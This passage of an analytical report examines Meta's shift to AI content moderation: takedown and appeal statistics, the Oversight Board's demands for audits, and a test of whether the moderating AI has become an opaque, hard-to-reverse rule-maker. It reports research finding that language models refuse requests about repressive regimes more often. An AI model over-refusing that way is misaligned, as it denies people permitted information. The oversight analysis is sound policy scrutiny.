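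Part of the fall may come from a change in measurement. In March, Meta said that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Changes in labelling can affect the figures. In late 2025, measured nudity on Instagram rose, and Meta attributed this to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If one AI removes nudity and another that misses the same kinds of pictures measures how much is left, the figures will understate what remains.

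### What the takedown counts can show

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship of gender and social-justice movements, collects reports of removed and restricted accounts. News outlets disagree about its count for the first half of 2026. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) and Arab48 both give 657 takedowns on Meta's platforms. Infobae, relying on Tech Times's description of the group's report, gives 657 incidents in 44 countries across all platforms, of which 514 were on Meta's. Infobae's version is more likely to be right, because a reporter could easily mistake the total for Meta's share but is unlikely to have made up the figure of 514.

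The usual comparison is with 210 cases on Meta in 2025. Cooperativa's *Más de 50 organizaciones denuncian ola de censura en plataformas de Meta* (2025) gave that number on 17 December, so it probably doesn't cover the full year, and Cooperativa doesn't clearly limit it to Meta. The article also gives 81 for 2024, so the count was rising well before Meta's announcement in March 2026. An increase from 210 to 514 in half the time would still be large, but some of it may reflect more people knowing where to report.

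The count doesn't prove that any decision was wrong or that AI made it. For example, accounts that supported President Lula da Silva disappeared from Instagram shortly before the second round of Brazil's election, and Meta says that most account removals in Brazil followed court orders or electoral rules. But Meta said it had restored more than half of the accounts removed in an earlier wave of takedowns, in late 2025, and that some of those suspensions were errors. So the group has found some real mistakes, but it hasn't established what caused them.

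Its figures on appeals may be more useful. Of 296 cases in which users reported an appeal, only 98 have a documented response, and nobody knows how many of those responses came from a person. But unanswered appeals predate the rollout. Hamit (2026), in *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content*, reports that 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, examined 3,520 cases from 2021 to 2025 and got no answer to nearly half of the 2,828 appeals it made for users. Both groups collect complaints, so neither figure is a rate for all users, and comparing them can't show whether appeals have got worse.

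### The Oversight Board's response

The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded within days of the announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They expected real benefits if the systems worked as Meta hoped, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less exposure to horrific material for human reviewers. They also worried about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights at the core of those decisions. This worry, from people who have spent years reading Meta's rules, is close to the discretion view.

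The Board's co-chairs asked Meta for independent oversight and regular audits of the models' actual performance. They also asked it to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, including results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. An average of 13 per cent fewer mistakes does not meet that request. The co-chairs offered the Board as the independent assessor, so they have an institutional interest in Meta's answer, but the request for test results would make sense whoever did the assessing.

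In July 2026 the Board published research finding that language models refused requests about repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The Board called this "censorship by proxy". The study covered models from both Google and Meta, so moving from Gemini to Muse Spark doesn't obviously avoid the problem. But the research looked at what models will write, and a model that won't write criticism of a ruler may still leave up criticism that other people post.

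In the inquiry it opened on 1 October, the Oversight Board asks for evidence on most of what outsiders don't know about Meta's system. The topics include how platforms should route difficult cases to people, how appeals should work, and how well models handle images, video and languages with little training data. The Board's report will offer guidance to the whole industry, and Meta will be free to ignore it. The Board may learn things that it can't tell users, since its access to Meta's system is confidential.

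### The four questions applied to Meta

The first of the test's four questions is whether the delegate settles matters that the rules leave open. Meta's AI almost certainly does. Meta says that the new systems understand rapidly changing slang, regional code words and the meanings of emojis, and no policy team could list all of these in advance. The model therefore decides whether a particular emoji under a photograph of a fighter counts as praise. Its answers also carry over to later cases, because one system judges a very large number of posts.

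On public evidence, Meta's AI makes rules. It can still be subordinate to Meta if Meta can see those rules and reverse them. The company says that it tracks accuracy, watches for unexpected changes in performance and can quickly adjust a model, so it claims the power to reverse them. But accuracy can only be measured against answers Meta already has, so tracking it won't reveal the rules a model makes on questions that nobody at Meta has considered. Employees told the Guardian that the systems are opaque even to people inside the company. One said that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how posts are classified and ranked, which makes some decisions very hard to explain. If that is typical, and if the teams that would look for patterns in the decisions have shrunk or gone, Meta has a formal right to reverse the model's rules but little practical ability to do so. Outsiders can't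 tell how typical it is, so the answer to the third question is unknown.

It is also unknown whether the AI can alter its own mandate. Nothing public suggests that a model can edit the Community Standards or its own prompt. But the models learnt from decisions by human reviewers, and if people handle fewer than one request in ten for some types of content, Meta will have far fewer new human decisions to train on. The models' own verdicts would be an easy substitute. Meta says that people train its AI, but that leaves open whether they check each verdict before a later model learns from it.

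So the AI is at least a subordinate rule-maker. If the employees' description is true of the whole system, the AI has become a governance actor, even though Meta's experts still write all of the published policy.

### The seven clauses

In this table, "met" means Meta has published the limit, "unmet" means its published commitments fall short, and "unknown" means Meta may have such a limit internally but the public can't check.

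| Clause | Verdict | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of rules | Met | The AI enforces the published Community Standards |
| Permitted sanctions | Unknown | Meta doesn't say which penalties the AI may impose alone |
| Error ceilings | Unknown | Each model must meet accuracy benchmarks, which Meta hasn't published |
| Actions reserved to people | Unmet | Meta promises a human final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but not on bans themselves or on appeals about posts |
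| Duty to refer | Unknown | People handle the most complex decisions, but Meta doesn't explain how those cases reach them |
| No precedent without adoption | Unknown | Human decisions trained the models, and the status of the models' own verdicts is unclear |
| Emergency powers | Unknown | Meta promises faster responses to events, without saying who declares an emergency or when it ends |

"Met" is slightly generous for the list of rules, because Meta hasn't said which sections of the Community Standards the AI already enforces, and in a few countries its software also blocks posts automatically to comply with local law. Meta imposed more than 27 million restrictions under local law across Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025.

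The gap in the reserved actions is the most serious one that outsiders can confirm. If Meta's AI removes the sister's tribute, she can appeal, but Meta has not promised that a person will read her appeal. (In the EU, the DSA at least requires staff to supervise the decision.) She may also deal with AI before and after the appeal, because Meta's new AI support assistant can help users report posts, see why their own were removed and follow what happens next. It typically responds in under five seconds, which is convenient for resetting a password, but a quick answer helps a user disputing what "praise" means only if it leads to someone with the authority to change the outcome.

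Five of the seven verdicts are "unknown", and this should count against Meta to some extent, because users can't invoke limits they have never seen and the company could revise a benchmark after failing it, which leaves auditors unable to hold it to one. Meta could remove much of the doubt by publishing accuracy benchmarks and results for each language. This would reveal little that helps spammers, and the company already has people labelling samples in several languages to measure precision.

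Meta's conditions all concern how a model gets the job, and its text doesn't provide for the mandate to expire. If a deployed model starts to do worse than the reviewers it replaced, Meta says it can "adjust or refine" it, but doesn't commit to returning the work to people. Doing so is becoming less practical because Meta plans to rely less on outside vendors, who supply many of its reviewers. Where models handle 90 per cent of requests, giving them all back to people would multiply the human workload by ten. If Muse Spark failed, returning to Gemini would be easier than returning to people, as long as Google still offered the old version and Meta had kept the prompts for it in working order.
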